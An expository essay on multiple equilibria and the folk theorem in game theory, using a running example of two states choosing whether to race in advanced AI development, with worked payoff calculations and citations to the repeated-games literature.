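# Multiple equilibria and the folk theorem as limits on predicting state behavior

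## What would a game have to show to predict what a state will do?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general form in 1944. Students of international politics soon took it up because arms races, crises and treaties all involve such decisions. For example, what a government gains from building a weapon depends on whether its rival builds one too. To model such a situation, an analyst writes down each side's options and stakes, then works out which combinations of choices are stable, meaning that no side would gain by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call a stable combination an equilibrium.

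Many games have several equilibria, so an analyst who has solved the game may still not know which outcome will occur. The problem is especially severe when rivals interact repeatedly. A family of results called the folk theorem shows that patient players can sustain almost any outcome, from permanent rivalry to full restraint. International relations scholars have argued for decades over how much this limits the prediction of state behavior, and the same question applies to recent models of competition between states for advanced AI.

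### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, define a game as any situation in which the outcome depends on the choices of two or more actors, called players. Treating states as players is a considerable simplification, since each state contains ministries, parties and companies that want different things. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what a player will do whenever it may have to choose. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, given everything it cares about. Till Grüne-Yanoff, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, warns against reading payoffs as money or material gain. If a player hates to break promises, for example, its payoffs should already reflect that. Payoffs also can't be compared between players, so a 3 for one state can't be equated with a 3 for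 another.

A player's best response is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash defined in 1950, is a set of strategies, one per player, that are all best responses to one another. In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) suggest testing for one by asking whether any player would want to reconsider if all of them announced their strategies at the same moment. They also describe an equilibrium as an agreement that needs no outside enforcement, because each party wants to keep it as long as the others do. That reading suits international politics, where no authority above states can enforce their agreements. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random between their options (a mixed strategy), but he did not prove that a game has only one.

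### Two states and a race

Suppose two states can each develop advanced AI. Each chooses Race (developing it at full speed) or Restrain (holding back) without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, so A doesn't need to predict what B will do. B is in the same position, so both race and each gets 1. No other cell passes the announcement check, because either state gains 2 by switching to Race from mutual restraint, and when only one state races, the other gains 1 by racing too.

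This is the prisoner's dilemma. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran the first version as an experiment at the RAND Corporation in January 1950, and Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The four numbers above are the usual ones, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a study that uses 38 games, lists them as the canonical version. Zagare and Slantchev recount that conflict scholars almost immediately saw the game as an explanation for arms races that were expensive for both sides and left neither more secure.

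This game is very convenient for prediction because the exact payoffs hardly matter. Mutual racing is still the only equilibrium if the lone racer's payoff rises from 5 to 7 or falls to 4. But the game is a poor guide to games in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* calls it "easy" and atypical, because most games in which the players' interests partly coincide have more than one equilibrium.

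### One number changed

Another version of the game gives the lone racer 2 instead of 5 and keeps every other payoff the same. The lower payoff might reflect a fear that a system built in a hurry would endanger its builder too.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by restraining if B restrains, 3 against 2, but still does better by racing if B races, 1 against 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), used the story to show how states can all end up worse off than necessary even when they would all be happy with the status quo.

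A's best choice now depends on p, the probability it assigns to B restraining. A's expected payoff is 3p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from racing, so restraint is better if p is above one half and racing is better if p is below it. At exactly one half A is indifferent, which allows a third equilibrium in which each state restrains with probability one half and averages 1.5. But even a slight change in a state's belief would make one option better for it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoffs are 3p from restraint and 1 + 4p from racing, so racing is better whatever the value of p.

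Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* argues that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, when exploiting the other side gains little, when mutual cooperation brings large gains, when mutual noncooperation is harmful, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. The first four conditions concern payoffs. The fifth is an expectation, which the payoff table does not include. It makes no difference in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but it decides the outcome of the stag hunt.

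The stag hunt has two stable outcomes even when two states play it only once, each has just two options, and both know the payoffs.

### What counts as a prediction

In his doctoral thesis, Nash justified his equilibrium concept partly by arguing that "a rational prediction should be unique" and that players who worked out the prediction should have no reason to depart from it. At the 1994 Nobel Prize seminar on Nash's work, the game theorist Eric van Damme pointed out that a justification that relies on uniqueness has a problem wherever a game has several equilibria. Grüne-Yanoff writes in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, to expect one particular equilibrium, an analyst has to suppose that some process leads all the players to expect it too.

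Still, uniqueness is slightly more than a prediction needs. Economists have a standard example in which two firms consider entering a market that can support only one of them. Leave random choice aside, and there are two equilibria, one with each firm in the market. Which firm enters, the model leaves open, as *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022) explains. But exactly one firm enters in both, so an economist who cares only about the number of firms, as in the version that *Estimating Economic Models with Testable Assumptions* (2020) takes from Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss, has a definite answer. (If the firms choose at random the agreement breaks down, since both may enter, or neither.)

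A game predicts what a state will do if its payoffs leave only one equilibrium, or several that agree on the behavior in question. In the stag hunt, the two stable outcomes are that both states race or both hold back. An analyst who sets aside the equilibrium in which states choose at random can therefore rule out one state racing alone, but can't predict whether there will be a race. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes such games as giving "set valued predictions", meaning a list of what may happen.

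How much a game's equilibria differ matters more for prediction than how many there are. One of the games behind *General Social Agents* (2025) has 10,051 equilibria in which all players use the same strategy, and *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2026) cites models of price competition with hundreds of millions. Even counts that large need not rule out a useful prediction. The 2026 paper compares three equilibria of a model in which two firms enter and leave a market, and finds that the long-run duopoly share, roughly how often both firms are active, differs across the three by 0.128 in the median case. Someone who can accept an error of 13 percentage points could ignore the multiplicity there. When the equilibria are Race and Restrain, no such approximate prediction is available.

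### Why predictions fail

A forecast drawn from a game can go wrong in three ways, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

The payoffs may be wrong. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the problem scholars use them to explain. In the running example, even a small error in the lone racer's payoff matters, because at 3.1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma with racing as the only equilibrium, while at 2.9 it is a stag hunt in which restraint is also stable. Nobody can measure what a lead in AI is worth to a government that precisely. Even in laboratories, where the experimenter sets the cash rewards, researchers usually just assume what their subjects prefer, a practice the economist Jörgen Weibull has criticized. But an analyst who is free to change the payoffs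 after every failure can make any model fit what happened without having predicted it.

Even when a game has the right payoffs, the players may not play an equilibrium. Dresher and Flood ran their 1950 experiment to show that people would not necessarily do so, and Holt and Roth report that players in the countless experiments since have often managed some degree of cooperation. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) covers over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games that were new to the players, and builds on earlier findings that people often violate the assumptions behind Nash equilibrium. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026), 78,657 people played eight classic games on a classroom platform, and their choices included the equilibrium choice but spread well beyond it. Governments have staffs and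 months to think, so the size of this gap may not carry over to them. But Holt and Roth give a reason to take the problem seriously for states in particular. Play in some games reaches equilibrium only after practice, and many military and political conflicts happen only once, so states have no chance to practice them.

Or there may be too many equilibria, and this trouble can outlast the repair of the other two. Give the analyst the exact payoffs of the stag hunt, and give both states governments that never fail to choose a best response. The analyst still cannot tell whether they will race. Better intelligence about what each government wants would not help, because the table already contains what they want. What it lacks is what each expects of the other. (Better measurement does help if it reveals that the states are really in a prisoner's dilemma, where one equilibrium is left.)

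When a game has several equilibria, rational states can look irrational to an observer. Suppose that A expects restraint and restrains, while B expects a race and races. Each has chosen its best response to what it expected, yet A gets 0, B gets 2, and the result is not an equilibrium. This can happen even when A's leaders reasoned well and the analyst had the payoffs right, though an observer might conclude otherwise. Multiple equilibria therefore limit prediction even under ideal conditions.

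### The same choice, year after year

States seldom choose only once. In a repeated game, the players face the same single-round game, called the stage game, repeatedly, and each can see the other's past moves. A strategy is a rule for choosing a move based on what has happened so far, such as "restrain this year if the rival restrained last year". Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, notes that five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma already give each player over two billion strategies. Counting only rules that react to the rival's moves is enough to reach that figure. Such a rule needs one choice for the opening round and one for each possible record of the rival's moves in later rounds, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices, and 2³¹ is about 2.1 billion.

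Game theorists compare long streams of payoffs using a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff of 3 in every round forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). When δ is 0.9, permanent mutual restraint is worth 30 and permanent mutual racing is worth 10. When δ is 0.5, they are worth 6 and 2.

Impatience lowers δ, and so does the chance that the game will end before the next round because a government falls or one side wins outright. If a state values a payoff next year at 95 percent of the same payoff today and sees a 10 percent chance that the rivalry will end before then, its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. Rasmusen points out that if the chance of ending is the same in every round, the expected number of rounds still to come stays the same however many have been played.

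The discount factor, δ, determines how much next year's reprisal matters to a state relative to this year's gain from racing. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, no reprisal can follow. When the game is repeated and δ is high enough, the loss from reprisals can exceed the gain from racing, and mutual racing is no longer the only equilibrium.

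## Why does repetition make so many outcomes stable?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, states can threaten reprisal through a strategy called grim trigger, in which a state shows restraint until either state races, then races forever. Suppose both states follow it and the payoffs are still 3 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for mutual racing, and when only one state races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

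A state that sticks to this plan gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ). A state that breaks it gets 5 once and 1 in every round after that, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. When δ is 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and racing is worth 14. When δ is 0.4, racing is worth more, at 5.67 compared with 5 for restraint.

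The threat also has to be believable. Once either state has raced, each expects the other to race in every later round. Racing is the best response to that, so neither would want to call off the punishment alone. This makes grim trigger a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one whose threats and promises would be worth carrying out after every possible history. Game theorists call what players would do in histories that never happen if everyone follows the plan off-path behavior. The whole punishment is off-path here, so an observer would see only restraint and not the threat that supports it.

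Permanent racing is an equilibrium too, at every discount factor. If B will keep racing whatever A does, A loses 1 by restraining this year and gains nothing later, however much it cares about the future. Both restraint and racing are therefore stable when the discount factor is above 0.5.

### Unequal arrangements

Equal restraint and permanent racing are only two of the possibilities. Suppose A races in the first round and every other round after that, while B always restrains. If either state departs from this pattern, both race forever. A gets 5 in one round and 3 in the next, while B gets 0 and then 3, even though the payoff table is symmetric.

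B accepts this pattern if the alternatives are worse. Multiplying the total value of a stream of payoffs by 1 − δ gives its average per round. In a round when A races, B averages 3δ/(1 + δ) by following the pattern and 1 by racing, so B follows it if δ is at least 0.5. B is more tempted to race in the quiet rounds, when A restrains and B could take 5. Following the pattern then gives B an average of 3/(1 + δ), and racing gives it 5 − 4δ. B follows the pattern if 4δ² − δ − 2 ≥ 0, which holds once δ reaches (1 + √33)/8, or about 0.84. A gains nothing by leaving the pattern in the rounds when it races, and in the quiet rounds a discount factor of 0.37 is enough to keep it from racing.

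The states could also take turns racing alone. The state whose turn it is to restrain gets 0 this year and 5 the next, and its average of 5δ/(1 + δ) beats permanent racing when δ is above 0.25. Both states do worse than under steady restraint, but taking turns requires less patience because the restraining state would gain only 1 by racing, not 2.

| Pattern, with permanent racing after any departure | Stable from δ of about | A's average at δ = 0.9 | B's average at δ = 0.9 |
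|---|---|---|---|
| Both always race | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| They take turns racing alone, A first | 0.25 | 2.63 | 2.37 |
| Both always restrain | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| A races every other round, B always restrains | 0.84 | 4.05 | 1.42 |

At 0.9, all four patterns are equilibria of the same game, and so is the mirror image of the last, in which B races instead of A. B tolerates A's racing because both states expect permanent racing if B objects. They could just as well have expected permanent racing if A raced at all. An observer who saw B tolerate A's racing would probably conclude that B was weaker or cared less about AI, but neither is true here.

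### The set of stable payoffs

Any list of patterns will be incomplete, so game theorists describe what repetition allows in terms of average payoffs. On a graph with A's average on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, the four cells of the table are the points (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1). The states can reach any point in the four-sided figure with those corners by playing different cells in different rounds, or by letting a lottery that both can see choose the cell. The points in this figure, which has an area of 10, are called the feasible payoffs.

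Some feasible payoffs can't arise in equilibrium, because a state would refuse them. A state's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as possible. The worst B can do to A is race, since A could get more if B restrained even occasionally. A's best response is to race too, which gives it 1. B's minmax payoff is also 1. Manea (2016) explains in *Repeated Games* that no Nash equilibrium can give a player less than its minmax payoff, because the player could always switch to its best response in each round.

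Cutting away everything below 1 for either state leaves a smaller four-sided figure, with corners at (1, 1), (4.33, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4.33). Its area is 6.67, two-thirds of the original. According to the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, every point in this region that gives both states more than their minmax is the average payoff of some equilibrium. (The theorem got its name because game theorists knew a version of it in the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof.) At the corner (4.33, 1), A races in two rounds out of three while B always restrains, so a very patient B might accept A racing in any share of rounds less than two-thirds.

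Repetition can make outcomes other than permanent racing stable even when elections and the risk of war make governments impatient. The theorem describes what happens as δ approaches 1, and Sorin (1986), in *On Repeated Games with Complete Information*, worked out what happens at lower discount factors. By Sorin's formula, taking turns becomes stable at δ = 0.25 with the payoffs of the running example. Below that value, permanent racing is the only equilibrium outcome.

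Sorin also found an exact solution for a prisoner's dilemma that differs from the running example only in that mutual restraint pays 4. When the discount factor is just under 0.25, the only equilibrium payoff is 1 for each player. At 0.25, every combination in which each player averages between 1 and 4 becomes an equilibrium payoff. These combinations form a square that covers four fifths of the area the folk theorem gives for players of unlimited patience. So the jump from one outcome to a great many can happen at a low discount factor, though how low depends on the payoffs. Sorin thought it quite difficult to compute the exact set of equilibrium payoffs at other discount factors.

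### Friedman's theorem and its limit

*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman 1971) proves the simplest version that allows for discounting. If feasible payoffs give every player more than some equilibrium of the one-round game does, and the players are patient enough, then some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game has those payoffs as its averages. The proof generalizes grim trigger. Players follow a pattern that produces the desired payoffs, and if anyone deviates, they play the one-round equilibrium forever. Nobody needs an extra incentive to punish, because everyone is already playing a best response.

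In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual racing gives both states their minmax payoff, so no punishment can be harsher than Friedman's threat to race forever. In the running example, Friedman's theorem therefore covers the whole region of area 6.67, and no other punishment could sustain permanent mutual restraint at a discount factor below 0.5.

In other games, the one-round equilibrium gives players too high a payoff to serve as a threat. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) use an example in which each player has two options, which could represent trading with a neighbor and placing it under embargo.

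| | B trades | B embargoes |
|---|---|---|
| **A trades** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **A embargoes** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Trading is better for each state whatever the other does, so in a single round both trade and get 1. But each can hold the other to 0 by imposing an embargo, so the folk theorem covers all feasible payoffs above 0, including many that are worse for both than trading. Friedman's threat to return to the one-round equilibrium cannot sustain these worse payoffs, because carrying it out would reward a state for deviating.

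The obvious alternative is to hold any player that deviates to its minmax payoff for long enough to wipe out its gain. If the others would do this however much it hurt them, the result is a Nash equilibrium, which gives the oldest form of the folk theorem. But in the embargo game the punisher gets −2 in each round while its target gets 0, so the punisher has a reason not to follow through. In the 1970s, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, answered that players could punish anyone who failed to punish, then anyone who failed to punish that, and so on. Because punishing hurts more than being punished in this game, each punishment in the chain has to last longer than the one before. This works if players give the distant future full weight. Fudenberg and Maskin show that it can fail with any discounting, because the extra rounds are too far off to count for much.

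### Making punishment worthwhile

Fudenberg and Maskin found a simple solution for two players. If either player departs from the original pattern, both minmax each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to it. If either departs during the punishment, the punishment starts again.

Suppose the states in the embargo game follow a public lottery under which they trade in three rounds out of four and embargo each other in the fourth, for an average payoff of 0.5 each. In an embargo round, a state could gain 1 by trading instead, since it would get 0 rather than −1. The punishment is one extra round of mutual embargo, which lowers its expected payoff in the next round by 1.5, from 0.5 to −1. Departing is worthwhile only if 1 is more than 1.5δ, so the pattern holds once δ reaches two thirds. The same calculation applies to a state that shirks the punishment round, because it also gains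 1 now and faces another punishment round next.

Repetition thus stabilizes an arrangement that gives both states half of what they would get by playing the one-round equilibrium every time. It can keep patient states harming each other in ways that neither would choose in a single meeting. The mathematics doesn't favor cooperation, although writers on international politics usually bring up repeated games to explain how rivals manage to cooperate.

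With two players, the theorem now holds without further conditions. For any feasible payoffs above both minmax levels, some subgame-perfect equilibrium delivers them if the discount factor is high enough. With three or more players, the theorem can fail. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which three players each choose one of two options, and all get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives anyone an average below one quarter, at any discount factor below 1. Under any plan, at least one player can secure a quarter by departing from it. Because all three always get the same payoff, the others can't punish that player later without suffering equally, and they can't reward each other for punishing without rewarding the offender too.

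Fudenberg and Maskin therefore added a condition called full dimensionality. The set of feasible payoffs must have as many dimensions as there are players, so that it is possible to raise or lower one player's payoff separately from the rest. Under this condition, they prove the theorem for any number of players with a strategy in three phases, which Manea sets out step by step:

1. Everyone plays the pattern that gives the target payoffs. If one player departs, play moves to phase 2.
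2. The others hold the offender to its minmax for a fixed number of rounds, long enough to cost it more than it gained.
3. From then on, the offender gets slightly less than its target payoff, and everyone else gets a small bonus on top of what they would have had if they had been the offender.

If anyone departs in phase 2 or 3, phase 2 begins again with that player as the offender.

This is an equilibrium if no player gains from a single departure in any phase. The offender can't gain by departing during its punishment, because it is already responding as well as it can and departing would only restart the punishment. The punishers may lose heavily in phase 2, but one that shirks becomes the next offender and gives up its bonus in every later round. For a patient player, a small permanent bonus outweighs any loss that lasts a fixed number of rounds. The punishers therefore need a reward,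 and the proof requires that players' payoffs can vary separately, so that the punishers can be rewarded without rewarding the offender.

In 1994 Dilip Abreu, Prajit Dutta and Lones Smith weakened the condition. According to Manea, the theorem holds if no two players have the same payoff function after adjusting for scale and starting point. States competing over AI are unlikely ever to want exactly the same things, so the weaker condition excludes very few cases in international politics.

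### Rivals who can't see each other's choices

All of this assumes that each player sees what the others did, but governments often have to infer it from indirect signs. Cartel members face the same problem because they see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that somebody cheated or that demand was weak. In Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model of such a cartel, members keep output low until the price falls below a threshold, compete for a set number of rounds, and then go back to colluding.

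A similar plan can work in the running example. Suppose the states see only a public alarm, which sounds in 10 percent of rounds when both restrain and in 60 percent when one races alone. They agree to race for four rounds after each alarm and then return to restraint. At δ = 0.9 this is an equilibrium, and each state's payoff averages about 2.53 per round. Three rounds of racing would be slightly too few to deter cheating. Neither state cheats in this equilibrium, so both know that every alarm is false. They race anyway, because if they ignored alarms, each would have a reason to race in secret.

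In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) give conditions under which such losses can be avoided and the full folk theorem holds, even though players see only a noisy public signal. The main condition is that the signal must help show who departed. There must be choices from which a departure by one player never produces the same probabilities of each public outcome as a departure by another. The alarm above doesn't help in this way when both states are restraining themselves, because it sounds equally often whichever one departs. The states can then only punish both by racing, which wastes payoffs.

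If the signal suggests that state A cheated, the states could switch for a while to a pattern that favors state B. This punishes A without reducing their total payoff, because B gains what A loses. When signals don't help identify which state cheated, some games fall short of efficient outcomes however patient the players are.

### What a record of behavior can rule out

Watching two states may not reveal which equilibrium they are in. In *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, Rasmusen (1992) pointed out that the usual theorems describe average payoffs over an endless game, which nobody observes. Rasmusen proved a version about behavior, in which any finite sequence of actions is consistent with some subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough and either full dimensionality holds or the repeated game has two suitably ranked equilibria.

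The idea behind the proof can be applied to the running example. Under one plan, A races and B restrains for the first ten years, both restrain from then on, and any departure brings permanent racing. At δ = 0.9, B gets nothing for ten years and then 3 forever, a discounted average of 1.05 from the start. Racing at once would give it 1. B therefore accepts ten years of getting less than its minmax, though it would not accept eleven. A plan of ten years of mutual racing followed by permanent restraint is even easier to support, because neither state gains by restraining alone in the racing years.

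Ten years of racing or restraint don't show which equilibrium two states are in. Rasmusen concludes that some models are empty because they have no observable implications. A modeler who finds an equilibrium that matches the record hasn't explained the record, because any record would have matched some equilibrium. The modeler still has to give a reason for preferring that equilibrium to the others.

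The theorem shows that many outcomes can be stable, but not every strategy that produces one of them is subgame perfect. Tit-for-tat, probably the best-known rule for sustaining cooperation, has a player restrain first and then copy the rival's last move. Two states that follow it will restrain forever. But if A races once, tit-for-tat has the two states take turns racing alone. At δ = 0.9, B would average 2.63 by retaliating and 3 by letting the offense pass, so it wouldn't want to carry out its threat to retaliate. Tit-for-tat therefore isn't subgame perfect here, although other strategies can easily sustain the same restraint.

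### Known endings and unusual players

So far the game has had no known last round. If the players of a prisoner's dilemma know that it will end after, say, round 100, both race in round 100 because there is no later round in which to punish racing. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they race then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Racing in every round is then the only equilibrium outcome.

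A stag hunt behaves differently because it has two equilibria, so the states can use one as a reward and the other as a punishment. Suppose they play the running example's version, in which the lone racer gets only 2, exactly twice. They plan for A to race and B to restrain in the first round, and for both to restrain in the second. If either departs from the plan in the first round, both race in the second. Each state could gain 1 by departing but would lose 2 in the next round, so the plan is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.5. The single-round prediction that neither state will race alone, random choice aside, therefore no longer holds once the game is repeated even once. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, restate their earlier result that a full folk theorem holds for long finite games in which every player has two different equilibrium payoffs in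 the single round.

A fixed ending leaves only one predicted outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, but that prediction is fragile. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, explained the cooperation that experimenters commonly see in such games by supposing that B thinks there is a small chance that A can only play tit-for-tat. An ordinary A then has a reason to imitate that type, because racing would reveal that it is not that type, and both would race from then on. B also has a reason to show restraint while A seems to be playing tit-for-tat, because it would gain far more from a long run of mutual restraint than it would lose in the one bad round it risks.

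They proved that in every equilibrium of this game, the number of rounds in which anyone races stays below a fixed limit, however long the game is. With the running example's payoffs and a 1 percent chance of the tit-for-tat type, their formula implies that A imitates tit-for-tat whenever more than 602 rounds remain. With a 10 percent chance, A does so whenever more than 62 remain. They describe these bounds as loose, so A may well keep imitating tit-for-tat until much closer to the end.

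They chose tit-for-tat, however, and they also tried a different assumption, in which each state suspects that the other would prefer to meet restraint with restraint. In the running example, each state sees a small chance that its rival has the payoffs of the stag hunt. Restraint until near the end is then an equilibrium, but so is racing throughout. If only one state's payoffs are in doubt, racing throughout is the only equilibrium. Three small doubts about the players thus lead to three different predictions, although in each case the players almost certainly have the ordinary payoffs.

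Fudenberg and Maskin turned this into a folk theorem. For two players, they showed that a long finite game can have an equilibrium with average payoffs as close as one likes to any feasible payoffs above the minmax levels. Each player needs only an arbitrarily small probability of being an unusual type designed for those payoffs.

For payoffs better than the one-round equilibrium, the type follows the desired pattern until someone departs from it, then plays the one-round equilibrium. A type that plays grim trigger produces restraint, and one that expects A to race every other round produces the lopsided arrangement, so the modeler's choice of type in effect determines the prediction.

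The less likely a grim-trigger type is, the longer the game must be for their proof to guarantee restraint. In the running example without discounting, the proof guarantees restraint in every round with at least 250 rounds to go if the chance of such a type is 1 percent, and with at least 25 to go if it is 10 percent. If a round is a year, 250 rounds is far longer than any government plans ahead. But the bound is only a sufficient condition, so restraint might survive in much shorter games.

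Doubt about when the game ends can also make many outcomes stable, even without any unusual types. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that if the number of rounds is very slightly short of common knowledge, a finitely repeated game has Nash equilibria that come close to any feasible outcome above the minmax levels. Common knowledge is a demanding standard because both players must know the number, know that the other knows it, know that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

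Benoît and Krishna showed that a small chance of meeting one unusual type of player, who is completely indifferent to what happens, is enough to support every outcome that the infinite game allows. Such a player is willing to carry out any punishment, even near the end of the game, when an ordinary player's threats would be empty. This result undercut a way of narrowing predictions that Fudenberg and Maskin had seen. If each outcome needed its own type, one could argue for or against an outcome by asking how plausible its type is. A state that holds a grudge forever, for example, might seem more believable than one that insists on being exploited every other year. But since a single type can support every outcome, an analyst who knew exactly which unusual type the states had in mind could still be unable to rule any outcome out.

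## When does repetition fail to support restraint?

Grim trigger keeps both states restrained because a state that races gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round. The threat is weaker if later rounds may never come, if the rival is slow to notice, if everyone knows which round is the last, or if racing once permanently changes the game. Any of these can make restraint unstable, but other patterns may survive, so an analyst still can't necessarily predict a single outcome. In the running example, steady restraint needs a discount factor of at least 0.5, but the states can take turns racing alone at a factor as low as 0.25. Permanent racing is the sole outcome only if the factor is below 0.25.

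### A contest that may end soon

Suppose both states value a payoff next year at 95 percent of the same payoff today, and each year there is a chance h that one side wins decisively and the game ends. Neither state can affect h or who wins. The discount factor is then 0.95(1 − h), and restraint is stable only if h is below about 0.47. If h is 0.4, the factor is 0.57 and restraint is stable. If h is 0.5, the factor is 0.475 and restraint fails.

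At 0.475, the states can't sustain even one year of mutual restraint. To pass up the gain of 2 from racing this year, a state would have to expect an average payoff of at least 3.21 a year from next year on. They can't both expect that, because their combined payoffs never exceed 6 a year. They could still take turns racing as long as h is below about 74 percent. When h is between 47 and 74 percent, the analyst can rule out joint restraint but can't say whether the states will race every year or alternate. The model predicts a single outcome only when h is above 74 percent.

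These limits apply to each round, and a round lasts as long as a state needs to see what its rival did and respond. If the states could respond every quarter, restraint would hold even with a 49 percent chance of a decisive win each quarter, or a 93 percent chance of one within a year. A contest that will probably end soon can therefore support restraint if the rivals react quickly enough.

The chance of a decisive win might also rise as AI improves, which would lower the discount factor. Suppose both states know that the factor will one day fall below 0.25 and stay there. From that day on, both will race, so they also race in every earlier round, as they would in a game with a known last round. This happens even if the factor is now 0.95 and falls very slowly.

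An example from Benoît and Krishna shows how much the result can depend on the payoffs. In their prisoner's dilemma, each state gets 2 if both show restraint and 0 if both race, while a state that shows restraint alone gets −3. The discount factor starts near 1 and falls toward one half. If the lone racer gets 5, permanent racing is the only equilibrium outcome, however slowly the discount factor falls. If the lone racer gets 4 and the discount factor falls slowly enough, any feasible payoffs above the minmax levels can arise in equilibrium.

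Real states can also choose how fast to develop AI, not just whether to race. Benoît and Krishna restate a 1995 result by Douglas Bernheim and Aniruddha Dasgupta about players who choose from a continuous range. In such games, some cooperation can survive even if the chance of another round shrinks toward zero, provided it doesn't shrink too fast. Even a tenfold fall every round is slow enough. The players can agree to slow down very slightly, and because neither gains much by breaking the agreement, a very small threat is enough to protect it.

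### Racing that comes to light late

The analysis so far has assumed that a state's rival detects racing after one round. If detection takes k rounds, the racing state receives 5 in each of them before permanent racing begins. Its average payoff is then 5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ, and restraint is at least as good if δᵏ is at least 0.5. This assumes that the rival can't infer the racing sooner from its own payoffs, which is plausible if the harm from falling behind comes only later. The table combines this condition with the yearly chance of a decisive win, treating each round as a year.

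| Rounds before the rival responds | Lowest δ at which restraint is stable | Highest h at which restraint is stable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 26% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 11% |
| 8 | 0.92 | 3% |

With a delay of 14 rounds, restraint fails even if the contest is certain to continue. Splitting the year into shorter rounds doesn't help if detection still takes just as long, because the delay k then spans proportionally more rounds. Delay also makes it harder to take turns, though less so. A two-round delay raises the discount factor needed for taking turns from 0.25 to 0.63, so between 0.63 and 0.71 the states could take turns but could not sustain mutual restraint.

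How long a state profits from racing also depends on how soon it can deploy a new system. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes deployment lags.

### A last round

If both players know which round is last and have no doubts about each other, racing is the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Benoît and Krishna trace this to the final rounds. They show that patient players can sustain nearly any outcome in a long game if its endgame has several equilibria whose payoffs differ enough to serve as threats.

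In one of their endgames, the players divide a fund. Each announces a split, and they receive their shares only if the announcements match. In the running example, a fund worth 4 would be just enough to deter racing if the states barely discount the future. The states plan to restrain throughout and take 2 each from the fund, but if one of them races, both announce a split that gives it nothing. A state that races in the last round therefore gains 2 from racing and loses its 2 from the fund.

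The fund can be smaller if the states move more often. If a round lasts a year but they can change course every month, racing in the last month gains only a sixth, and a fund worth a third is enough. Benoît and Krishna prove that a fund of any size is enough if players move frequently enough and are patient. A deadline therefore doesn't rule out restraint if the rivals will still have something to settle afterwards, such as access to each other's markets.

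### Games that change as states play them

In a repeated game, the players face the same choices and payoffs every round. In a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, payoffs depend on a situation that can change from round to round (technically a "state", but here that word means a country). The situation might be the size of one country's lead in AI, which the players' own choices may change.

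Even a change that nobody controls can make restraint harder. Suppose all payoffs are m times their usual size this year and will then return to normal. A state that races this year gains 2m, while the punishment still lowers its payoff by 2 in every later year, so restraint is stable only if m is at most δ/(1 − δ). This limit is 9 at δ = 0.9 but only about 1.3 at δ = 0.57.

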